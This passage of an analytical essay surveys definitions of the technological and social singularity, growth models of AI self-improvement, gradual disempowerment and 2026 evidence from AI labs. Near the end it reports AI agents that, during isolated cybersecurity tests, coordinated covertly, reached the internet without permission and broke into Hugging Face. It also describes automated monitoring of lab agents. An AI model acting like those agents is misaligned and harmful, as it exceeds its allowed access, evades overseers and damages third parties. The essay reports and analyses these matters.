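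The paper uses "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. In Kendiukhov's logarithmic case, growth accelerates forever but never becomes infinite, which is why the two need separate names.

To test for self-sustaining acceleration, the authors multiply three numbers and check whether the product is above 1:

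1. The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient, in the long run, when research effort rises by 1%. The authors estimate that efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year, so they set this at 1.
2. The response of research to capability measures how much a better AI model adds to research effort. The authors have almost no direct evidence for it.
3. The response of capability to algorithms measures how much better models get when algorithms become more efficient. They put this at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many tests.

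The product is above 1 if the second number is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%, because a further point requires algorithms about 15% more efficient, which take about 15% more research effort to develop at the same pace. If the better model adds more than that, the next point comes sooner. If it adds less, progress slows unless people add staff or computers.

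The paper estimates the actual figure from a survey in which engineers at Anthropic, an AI company, reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over the 16 points by which the company's models had improved since February 2025, that gain comes to about 9% a point. The paper describes this as probably too high, because the fourfold gain is likely an overestimate. On these figures there is no self-sustaining acceleration yet, but progress can still be very rapid because companies are adding staff and computers quickly.

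The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below 9%. But research effort may also be more than tripling as laboratories devote more computing power to AI researchers, which would push the threshold back up. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose". Cunningham and colleagues think research has become more responsive to capability, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

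Growth models also explain how acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's computing to zero, the total would only halve. AI might also get rapidly better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms without getting much better at other work. Progress in algorithms would then accelerate sharply while the economy continued much as before.

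### Thorstad's case and the best reply

Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence. He argues against the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He points out that at 2% a year, the rate in the worked example, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

He gives five reasons for doubt. First, extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Second, good ideas get harder to find. Third, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. For example, speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm can never make it more than ten times faster. Fourth, energy, money and the laws of physics set limits. Fifth, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought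 only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and performance on similar tasks.

His example for the second reason is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, so companies had to put in eighteen times the effort, or slightly more than four doublings, to keep up the pace. But at one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled between 21 and 22 times over the same period. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of input, the figure Davidson and colleagues use as evidence for acceleration.

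So growth can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, provided that the improved chips supply enough additional research. Thorstad argues that even slight diminishing returns become large over many cycles, but the gains compound too, and the outcome depends on which compounds faster. His evidence from chess has a similar difficulty, because the rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so the odds keep multiplying as ratings rise steadily.

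The most direct reply is *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought. They distinguish weak and strong versions of the hypothesis and argue that the weak one is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also present evidence and a mathematical model to support the strong growth that Thorstad doubts.

They assume that doubling effective computing power roughly doubles the supply of AI researchers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, objected that each new human researcher brings different ideas and training, while each new AI is an identical copy. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring humans has to settle for increasingly less talented ones. The commenter accepted this for the first couple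 of copies but expected diminishing returns after that, because all the copies would share the same blind spots and science advances through disagreement between different people. Sustained acceleration would depend on large numbers of copies, and neither of them has evidence about how much the ten-thousandth would add.

Thorstad therefore has a stronger case about how long acceleration could last than about whether it could begin. The estimates come from a few decades of research by humans, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the responses they measure to change as bottlenecks appear. But Thorstad also thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, and the 2026 calculation doesn't support that much confidence.

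If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, which he treats as too slow for an intelligence explosion. But twenty years is a short time for a society to adapt. It is about half a working life, and some countries take longer than that to reform their pensions.

### One curve, two societies

The fullest model in Cunningham and colleagues' paper has variables for algorithms, AI capabilities, researchers, data, economic output and three uses of computing power. It includes researchers' labour but not their wages or whether they could refuse to do the work. Output is a country's production or a company's revenue, and the model leaves out who receives it. It also has no variables for courts, unions or votes.

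The authors discuss some of these matters after the equations. They think institutions might lag behind rapid progress, and political elites might use a temporary gain in power to capture those institutions. Davidson and colleagues go further and link each kind of explosion to a distribution of power. They expect one driven by software alone to concentrate power in whoever owns the chips and algorithms, possibly a single company, and one that also needs mines and factories to spread power across many countries. This inference is reasonable because people who control a necessary input can bargain with it. But it depends on who owns chips and factories today, and governments could change that without changing the returns to research.

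Suppose AI capability doubles in twelve months, doubles again in six and again in three, and then levels off. Economic output doubles over the following decade. These curves could describe a country where one company owns the chips and the models. It lays off most of its researchers once AI can do their work, and its customers lay off their accountants and designers. Most of the extra income goes to shareholders. Elections continue, but no government dares to reject the company's terms because ministries have come to depend on its systems.

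The same curves could describe a country where a public agency owns the data centres and leases them to hundreds of firms. AI can do the researchers' work here too, but the law protects their jobs, and they spend their time checking the AI's proposals. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by defining research as automatable when AI could do it equally well at equal cost, whether or not anyone replaces the humans. The additional income pays for a 25-hour working week. An elected assembly votes on every new model, and it approved all three, although it could have flattened the curve by refusing one.

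The paper's list of useful data includes the share of AI's economic value that AI companies capture, because that share affects how much money they can put back into computing. It might also help to tell the two countries apart.

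## Defining the singularity by what happens to society

Most definitions of the singularity, like the growth models, leave out who owns the machines, who works and who decides. Scholars of religion did find a vision of a new society in the literature, but they thought the idea went back about two thousand years.

### A religious pattern

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compares popular science books about robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The religious texts have three main elements. People feel alienated in the present world, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect purified bodies so that they can live in it. Geraci finds the same elements in the books on AI, which present them with the authority of science. Geraci and Robinson list Revelation and 1 Corinthians among the religious models, and Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans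 Moravec among the authors who borrow from them. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, attributes the same dream to their present-day successors, who promise that technology will fix a broken world, extend the life of the body and free the mind from its material limits.

Kurzweil has made many claims that such critics can cite. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, explain that he expects each technology to level off eventually and a new one to take over each time, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. He extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a time when intelligence saturates the universe. He has called the Singularity our "destiny", and he answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists.

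The comparison with religion helps explain why the idea attracts people who have no interest in transistors, since it offers them an answer to death. It may also explain why the idea survives when predicted dates pass. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal production to predict in the 1900s that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Good's first guess was 1978. Neither failure seems to have discouraged later forecasters much. The comparison may also explain why so few of these writers discuss property or government, because someone who expects to live in paradise has little reason to ask about either.

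None of this shows that the singularity won't happen. A belief held without adequate argument, which philosophers call fideism, can still be true. A chemist who searches for a malaria drug because she is terrified of dying may find one that works. But her fear is a reason to judge the drug by its clinical trial instead of her enthusiasm, because if she would have praised it whether or not it worked, her praise isn't evidence either way. Similarly, if fear of death would lead people to expect a singularity in any case, the number of people who expect one is little evidence of whether it will happen.

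The comparison with religion also fits some versions of the idea much better than others. Neither Chalmers's premises nor the 2026 calculation of returns to research includes new bodies or a heaven. Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions also don't depend on whether anyone hopes to live forever.

Eden included critics who compare belief in the singularity to religion in his 2013 collection, among them Diane Proudfoot, and Selmer Bringsjord with two co-authors. But he complains that phrases like "Rapture of the Nerds" delegitimise the debate and give a largely inaccurate impression that experts disagree about whether the subject matters. He is right that a nickname doesn't refute anything, but the impression of disagreement seems fairly accurate. Fisher and Severini find experts deeply divided over whether AI that matches human intelligence across many tasks is coming and would transform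 society at all.

They call those who expect it to do so transformationalists. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is only likely. In their view, the dispute with sceptics depends mostly on questions that knowing how to train a model doesn't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and what path technology follows in the long run.

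Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in an inevitable transformation creates pressure to compete. A company that is sure somebody will build such a machine has a reason to try to be first, and when it hurries, its rivals have a reason to hurry too. The belief can therefore change how companies and governments behave now, even if it is false.

### AI defined by its effects

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, wanted to know which future developments would affect the most people most deeply, so it looked for the largest changes in history and asked whether AI could match them. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

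A system that only read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments would qualify if it sped up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it wasn't conscious or good at most other things. A superintelligence that its makers switched off after a month would not qualify, because it would not have changed society enough.

Karnofsky admits that this leaves a great deal to judgment, so he adds a more detailed version. It counts AI as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

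- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

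Researchers could check the description about jobs before any transition took place by testing machines on a sample of tasks from 2016 and comparing costs. They couldn't check the descriptions about science and surveillance in advance, because both require a transition to have happened. But the description about jobs concerns what machines can do at a certain price, so the part of the definition that researchers could test in advance describes machines' abilities rather than their effects on society.

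The list of tasks is also fixed. In rich countries, machines now do most of the farm work that occupied most people in 1700, yet most adults there have jobs. If something similar happened again, AI could fit the description while unemployment barely rose. Karnofsky accepts that neither version of his definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything that fits the detailed version would quite likely fit the rough one. In 2016 he gave transformative AI a chance of at least 10% within twenty years. Anyone judging in 2036 whether it has arrived will have to decide what "comparable" means.

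In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) try to make the term "transformative AI" more precise. They find other definitions that are even vaguer, such as AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and note that consultants already describe AI as transforming business. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant an extremely large change, and that other people legitimately use "transformative" for smaller ones.

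Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose three levels of transformation, based on historical cases. Nuclear weapons transformed war and relations between states but had few uses in the rest of the economy. Electricity spread into nearly every industry and household. The agricultural and industrial revolutions went further and changed the kind of civilisation people lived in. At every level, the change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group, however motivated, could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. Getting rid of electricity today, for example, would very likely kill a great many people by disrupting health care and trade.

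Comparing AI with past technologies helps two people who disagree about whether it is transformative check whether one is thinking of the atom bomb and the other of the steam engine. The comparison is less useful for recognising a transformation early. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world GDP and war-making capacity over nearly four thousand years, and both rise sharply during the Industrial Revolution. But they date the revolution in Britain from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century, so someone living through its first decades would have seen only the start of the rise. They note that technologies with many uses often raise productivity only after people have made many complementary inventions. Flat productivity figures could therefore mean that AI is unimportant or that its main effects are still to come.

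Irreversibility is just as hard to establish early. A change counts as practically irreversible under their definition only once it exists, not while it is under way or merely expected. Forecasters could agree on a threshold beforehand, such as world output doubling within five years, but they would still have to wait five years to check it.

The two graphs also don't show who gains. Suppose ten people earn 10 each, and after a revolution one of them earns 190 and the others earn 5 each. Average income rises from 10 to 23.5, but nine of the ten lose half their income. War-making capacity is an even odder measure of progress, since a new bomb raises it regardless of who is bombed. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, during the revolution that both graphs show as a great advance. The phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution" covers both the mill owner's experience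 and the weaver's, without indicating which one most people should expect.

### Loss without a break

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe a loss that most people might never notice as a transition. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), people lose influence over their own society little by little, without any machine seizing power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the argument before criticising it. In his summary, AI becomes more capable than human experts in many connected fields, and people lose influence in three areas:

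- In the economy, AI replaces workers and then takes over economic decisions, until production no longer needs people.
- In culture, material made by AI changes how ideas and customs evolve, and may manipulate people by exploiting their weaknesses.
- In politics, AI comes to run an effective state bureaucracy in which citizens have no democratic part.

Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and at some point nobody can effectively reverse the process.

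This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A long general strike would ruin it, so it has to keep workers reasonably content. Twenty years later, it gets 80% from AI companies and 20% from wages. A strike now endangers at most a fifth of its revenue, and the companies have the bargaining power that workers used to have. Parliament still has the same formal powers, and elections still take place.

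This account is much more specific about society than anything in Ulam, Good or Chalmers, because it names the institutions and what people would lose in each. It also gives the singularity no clear date, since historians might agree afterwards that human affairs "as we know them", in Ulam's phrase, had ended without being able to say in which decade. Slow causes can still have sudden effects. In a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, which Jedlička also discusses, lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until they set off a collapse.

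In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from their diffusion, the slower process by which people and organisations start using them. A normal technology in this sense can still be important, as electricity was. A laboratory might develop a better diagnostic system in a month, but hospitals would still need to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. A definition by social effect would therefore have to date the singularity to the diffusion, which might come decades after the invention that marks it in a definition by mechanism.

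Slow diffusion gives people time to respond, but it can prevent the losses that Kulveit and his colleagues describe only if people use that time. Otherwise, the same losses would happen more slowly. Ministries and firms might take forty years to hand over their decisions to AI, but by the end people would still have lost control of them.

### Jedlička's social mechanisms

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would resist. His main objection to the scenarios by Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh is that the people in them see their society heading for disaster but do little to stop it.

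He blames technological determinism, which in its strong form is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. In its weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum matters most. He considers both scenarios deterministic, even though they discuss politics and culture at length, because all the feedback they describe makes the danger worse. Feedback can also reduce the danger. If AI puts many people out of work, for example, they may elect a government that restricts it, which may slow the job losses.

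Some forecasts exclude this possibility openly. Jedlička quotes a 2025 model in which AI reaches a singularity through self-improvement, on the assumption of "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. He still finds determinism useful for drawing attention to physical limits and mapping the technical routes AI might take. But he prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

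Jedlička then describes several social mechanisms, by which he means recurring processes through which people and institutions determine what a technology does.

At the most basic level, people act on their interpretation of a situation, and their actions can change it. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Economic theories and indices may similarly help to create the markets they describe. When a company lays off staff, whom the public blames may matter more than whether AI was really the cause.

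Shared beliefs can lead people to mobilise, which provokes others to mobilise against them. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, movements adopted his theory and tried to bring about what it promised, and their opponents organised in response. Jedlička imagines a similar division over AI. Employees and suppliers of AI companies, and others who depend on the industry, might become "AI-loyalists", while people who had lost their jobs or their independence might become "anti-AI radicals". He sees early signs in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the American screenwriters' demands for rules on AI. He points out that many of the threatened workers are now highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

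Path dependence means that early decisions restrict later ones, and lock-in makes those early decisions hard to reverse. In 1846, the British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. The standard chosen isn't necessarily the best engineered. Jedlička expects early choices about training data, safety rules and whether companies publish their models to leave similar traces, which he calls "foundational imprints", in later systems.

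Institutions also differ between countries, so AI may spread at different speeds and with different results. The European Union has binding AI law and a tradition of social insurance that might soften the effect of job losses. China's Communist Party can control the technology and what people say about it, while the United States has relied more on voluntary standards. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and his colleagues fear.

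The last mechanisms come from psychology. People become attached to whoever comforts them, and this may include machines. In one study Jedlička describes, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and the robots comforted them while their mothers were away. But people often want a freedom more when they feel someone is taking it away, a response psychologists call reactance. So a boy brought up partly by an AI tutor might grow up to defend such systems or to hate them.

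These mechanisms make a single smooth path less likely, but they don't clearly reduce the chance of disempowerment, because several of them could speed it up. Lock-in would make it harder to take decisions back from machines, and attachment would give the machines devoted human supporters. Jedlička doesn't estimate the strength of any mechanism, so their combined effect can't be calculated.

His historical cases are also better evidence that people resist than that they win. He acknowledges that the Luddites, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, often had only a short-lived direct impact. He says Kulveit and his colleagues consider revolt but assume that security forces strengthened by AI would contain it. The disagreement therefore depends largely on timing. A general strike is a serious threat while the government still depends on wage taxes, but in the example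 above it has lost most of its force twenty years later. Jedlička allows that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it, and by then it might be too late for the revolt to work.

### A break that comes first

Most accounts of the singularity, including von Neumann's remark, combine a technological break with a social one. Jedlička separates them, defining the technological singularity as the appearance of a particular kind of AI and the social singularity as a break in society that people cause because they expect the technological one. They act as if it had already begun, or treat it as inevitable, and their actions change how AI develops.

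Suppose most voters come to believe that superintelligence is five years away. Workers stop training for careers they expect to disappear, savers move their money, and a new party wins an election by promising to close the largest data centres. All of this could happen before any machine had designed a better one, or even if no machine ever did.

Jedlička describes several ways events could continue. The social break might stop AI research, making the prediction of a technological singularity self-defeating. The warnings might fail, and the technological singularity might follow anyway. A government might suppress the opposition and come out stronger, which could delay change for decades. There might also be a revolution against the AI companies, or a counterrevolution against those trying to restrain them. Different countries could take different courses.

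Jedlička reverses the usual treatment of society in discussions of the singularity. Chalmers classed a deliberate ban on AI as a defeater, something that might interrupt the process he was studying. Jedlička instead studies the events that lead to the ban, and the machine may never appear.

He doesn't try to predict when a social singularity might occur, because even participants usually fail to foresee revolutions. He refers to theories in which small differences decide whether a crowd acts. Suppose an AI company has 100 employees, each of whom will join a walkout once enough colleagues have left. One will leave before anyone else does, another needs one colleague to have left, another needs two, and so on up to ninety-nine. Each departure prompts the next until everyone has left. But if the employee who needed one colleague needs two instead, the first person walks out and everyone else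 stays. A survey of the staff would find almost the same opinions in both cases.

### Telling it apart from ordinary politics

Jedlička's paper is conceptual and reports no new data. He uses history to suggest what might happen, and acknowledges that he hasn't turned his mechanisms into a systematic method for building scenarios. He writes that a social singularity is more than backlash, protest or delay by regulators, and that people's responses must be powerful enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI, but he doesn't give a test for recognising one.

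Including governance makes this condition very easy to satisfy. If a parliament worried about future AI requires companies to file a yearly report, it has redirected governance slightly, but hardly anyone would call that a break in history. A stricter test, built from his own wording, would require that people are responding to an expected threshold, that they substantially change the course of AI, and that the way society works changes abruptly and permanently. The table applies this test to three real or realistic cases and two imaginary ones.

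| Case | Is it a response to an expected threshold? | Does it substantially change the technology's course? | Is there a lasting social break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites attack power looms | No, the looms were already in use | Not for long | No |
| Screenwriters win rules on AI | Partly, but AI tools already existed | In one industry | No |
| A parliament requires yearly safety reports | Possibly | Slightly | No |
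| Mass strikes over predicted superintelligence lead several governments to close large data centres and take over AI companies | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the new arrangements last |
| Governments that expect superintelligence put laboratories under military command and spend a tenth of national income on them | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the new arrangements last |

The last case is a race to build superintelligence, which involves no protest. Jedlička writes mostly about resistance, but he also says that anticipation may accelerate the technology, so such a race could be a social singularity too. The competitive pressure that Fisher and Severini describe could plausibly cause such a race. Calls to slow AI, like those made in 2026, are clearly a response to expectations, but they change the course of the technology only if somebody acts on them.

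The most informative evidence would be how people respond to a change in the forecast. Suppose a large movement against AI has formed, and then most experts conclude that superintelligence is at least fifty years further off than they had thought. If the movement dissolves, its members were probably responding to the expected arrival of superintelligence. If it continues because rents, wages or surveillance are as bad as before, it was probably an ordinary political conflict with AI among its grievances. Real movements would contain both kinds of people, so the test would indicate the proportion of each. The same test works for an arms race, because a government that keeps spending after the forecast changes must have had other reasons.

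Two of Jedlička's historical examples, the Luddites and the threshing-machine rioters, fail this test because they were responding to machines that already existed. The bank run passes, because the customers act on a prediction and would not act if they didn't believe it. Marx's followers are a mixed case, because they had both a prediction and many grievances about the present. This leaves little historical evidence that expecting a technology can by itself cause a break in a whole society.

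It would be harder still to show that a social singularity had prevented a technological one. If governments banned advanced AI research and no superintelligence appeared, the ban might have worked, or superintelligence might have been impossible anyway. Auditors can check the bank's accounts from the day before the panic to find out whether it was sound, but there are no comparable records for a machine that was never built. If one country continued the research, its results might show what the others had prevented. A ban that succeeded everywhere would remove that comparison.

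## Testing the definitions against AI in 2026

Jedlička's social singularity depends on people expecting a technological one. By 2026, two prominent AI executives were telling the public that the technological one had arrived. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote much the same on X. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, and complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives making the claim had defined the word.

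### What the claims mean

Altman had made a version of the claim a year earlier, in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He didn't define the singularity there either, but he expected it to happen "bit by bit", with each new wonder soon becoming routine. He described progress as one smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is close to Kurzweil's accelerating change and has the same problem with dates, since nothing on such a curve marks 2025 as the start of a takeoff.

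Altman predicted life beyond the event horizon, so he can't have meant it as a limit on prediction. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, that whole classes of jobs would disappear, and that the world would become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He did mention a mechanism, which was that researchers were using AI to help them make better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that it differs from a system that updates its own code without help.

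Journalists have supplied the missing definition in different ways. Fortune (2025) took Altman's event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. A year later in the same magazine, Quiroz-Gutierrez explained the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. A mediocre system that found one small improvement to its own training would meet only the first definition, while a superhuman system that human engineers built without AI's help would meet only the second.

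Musk's remarks are harder to interpret. In January 2026 he said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to an event horizon, a point of no return (LaPresse, 2026). A few weeks later, he called Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, "Just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that people use much less than a billionth of the Sun's power (Fortune, 2026). The first remark concerns what people can still undo and the second concerns the size of the economy, and agents posting messages to one another are poor evidence about either. Musk also predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as a person in every area) would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026). This is a good reason to give his claims little weight, but he could still be right this time.

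In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and wrote that it "is starting to happen" across the industry. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reserved the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and added, "We are not there yet".

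The two statements are compatible if a process can begin long before it is complete. Amodei allows for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he asks for speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. But people who read only the June page will think that recursive self-improvement hasn't happened, while those who read only the September essay will think that it has begun, although both are about the same laboratory.

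Also in September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) took a more cautious position in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They think the gains from automated research have not yet reached the threshold for one but are probably approaching it, and they describe the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady".

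In the same month, Amodei wrote that progress had sped up drastically and his colleague Clark signed a paper that called it largely steady. Both could be right, because one fast summer hardly changes an average over several years. But Amodei's claim depends on a few months of data.

### Measurements from inside the laboratories

The most direct evidence is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share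 of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Chan and colleagues describe the same 26% as work that AI completed "autonomously", with only high-level human supervision, which seems to imply more independence than "leads" does.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models for the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-produced work is risky. A consistent bias in AI's favor would distort the index's level more than its trend, so the steep rise is probably real.

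Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work wouldn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose a team of people completes 100 tasks a month, then gives Claude another 35 that nobody would have done before. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but the original work goes no faster. Suppose instead that Claude takes over 26 of the original 100 tasks and finishes them instantly. The people complete the other 74 in 74% of the time, so the team works about 1.35 times as fast. An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it, would need something closer to a tenfold increase.

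Counting code or agents gives much larger numbers. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, whereas Chan and colleagues put the number of human researchers at frontier companies in the thousands. If each agent contributed as much as one researcher, Anthropic would have multiplied its workforce several times over, and its progress should have jumped. Either an agent contributes far less than a researcher, or something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, is limiting progress.

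OpenAI has published a different kind of measure. In September it announced an "automated research intern". GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, says OpenAI reports that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη εποπτεία* (2026), about 70% of OpenAI's researchers use four or more agents, and the company aims to have a fully automated researcher by 2028. But the length of a task doesn't indicate how much it matters, and a system that completes many long tasks can still fail at others. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

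The length of tasks AI systems can complete has also grown unevenly. Using METR's measurements, Chan and colleagues report that it doubled roughly every 7 months at first and has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. That looks like an acceleration, and Anthropic presents it as one. Research led by AI can't have caused it, because the speed-up began in 2024 and Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026. More money, more chips or better training methods are more likely causes, perhaps with some help from AI in a lesser role.

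An intelligence explosion might also be hard to notice at first. Chan and colleagues calculate what could happen after AI had taken over all AI research, starting with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Their main assumption is the return to research effort, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Estimates for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, although in two of them the plausible range extends below 1. Using the average of these estimates, they find that each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress would then become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

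But on the same assumptions, progress is only about 31% faster after the first doubling, and takes about nine months to double in speed. Current measures are probably too crude to detect a 31% change. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. They want governments to watch for the onset of an explosion, but admit in a note that defining one precisely is "tricky" and leave it for future work. They also warn that their figures for the return to research may be too high. The figures come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips.

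Outsiders can't see most of the relevant evidence. METR, a nonprofit, had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Publishing everything might therefore still not settle whether Amodei is right about the summer.

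### Control, work and politics

In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Hundreds of them coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances that included this incident.

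Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to escape human control, and also to set its own goals and sustain itself. He thought the agents had crossed a boundary but had done nothing to meet the second condition, since they were still pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could shut them down. Marcus conceded even less. He pointed out that a human had launched the exercise, that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards were not in place, and that people could still switch the technology off but chose not to, mainly out of greed.

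Marcus's last point is weaker than he suggests. Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would keep everyone building even if they were afraid. If people can stop but reliably don't, the outcome may be much the same as if they couldn't. "Beyond human control" might mean that nobody can stop a system or that nobody stops it in time, and the Hugging Face attack was out of control only in the second sense.

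Routine supervision at Anthropic is also mostly automatic. Mint reports that a monitor checked every action by the company's agents before it took effect, and that in August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passed on about 50 to people. Humans made the rules, but on these figures they looked at about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. This is a small example of the delegation that Kulveit and his colleagues worry about, although it is inside one company, which could presumably hire more reviewers.

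Evidence about ordinary jobs points the other way. Marcus quotes a Wall Street Journal report that large employers had begun to add staff again, at least modestly. Some executives said that AI's costs and limitations meant they needed more people, and others wanted to rehire after layoffs. This is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of paid work. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do, because many employers had also stopped hiring out of worry about the economy. Total headcount also doesn't show who gets the jobs. It stays the same if a company dismisses ten young clerks and hires ten experienced electricians for its data centre.

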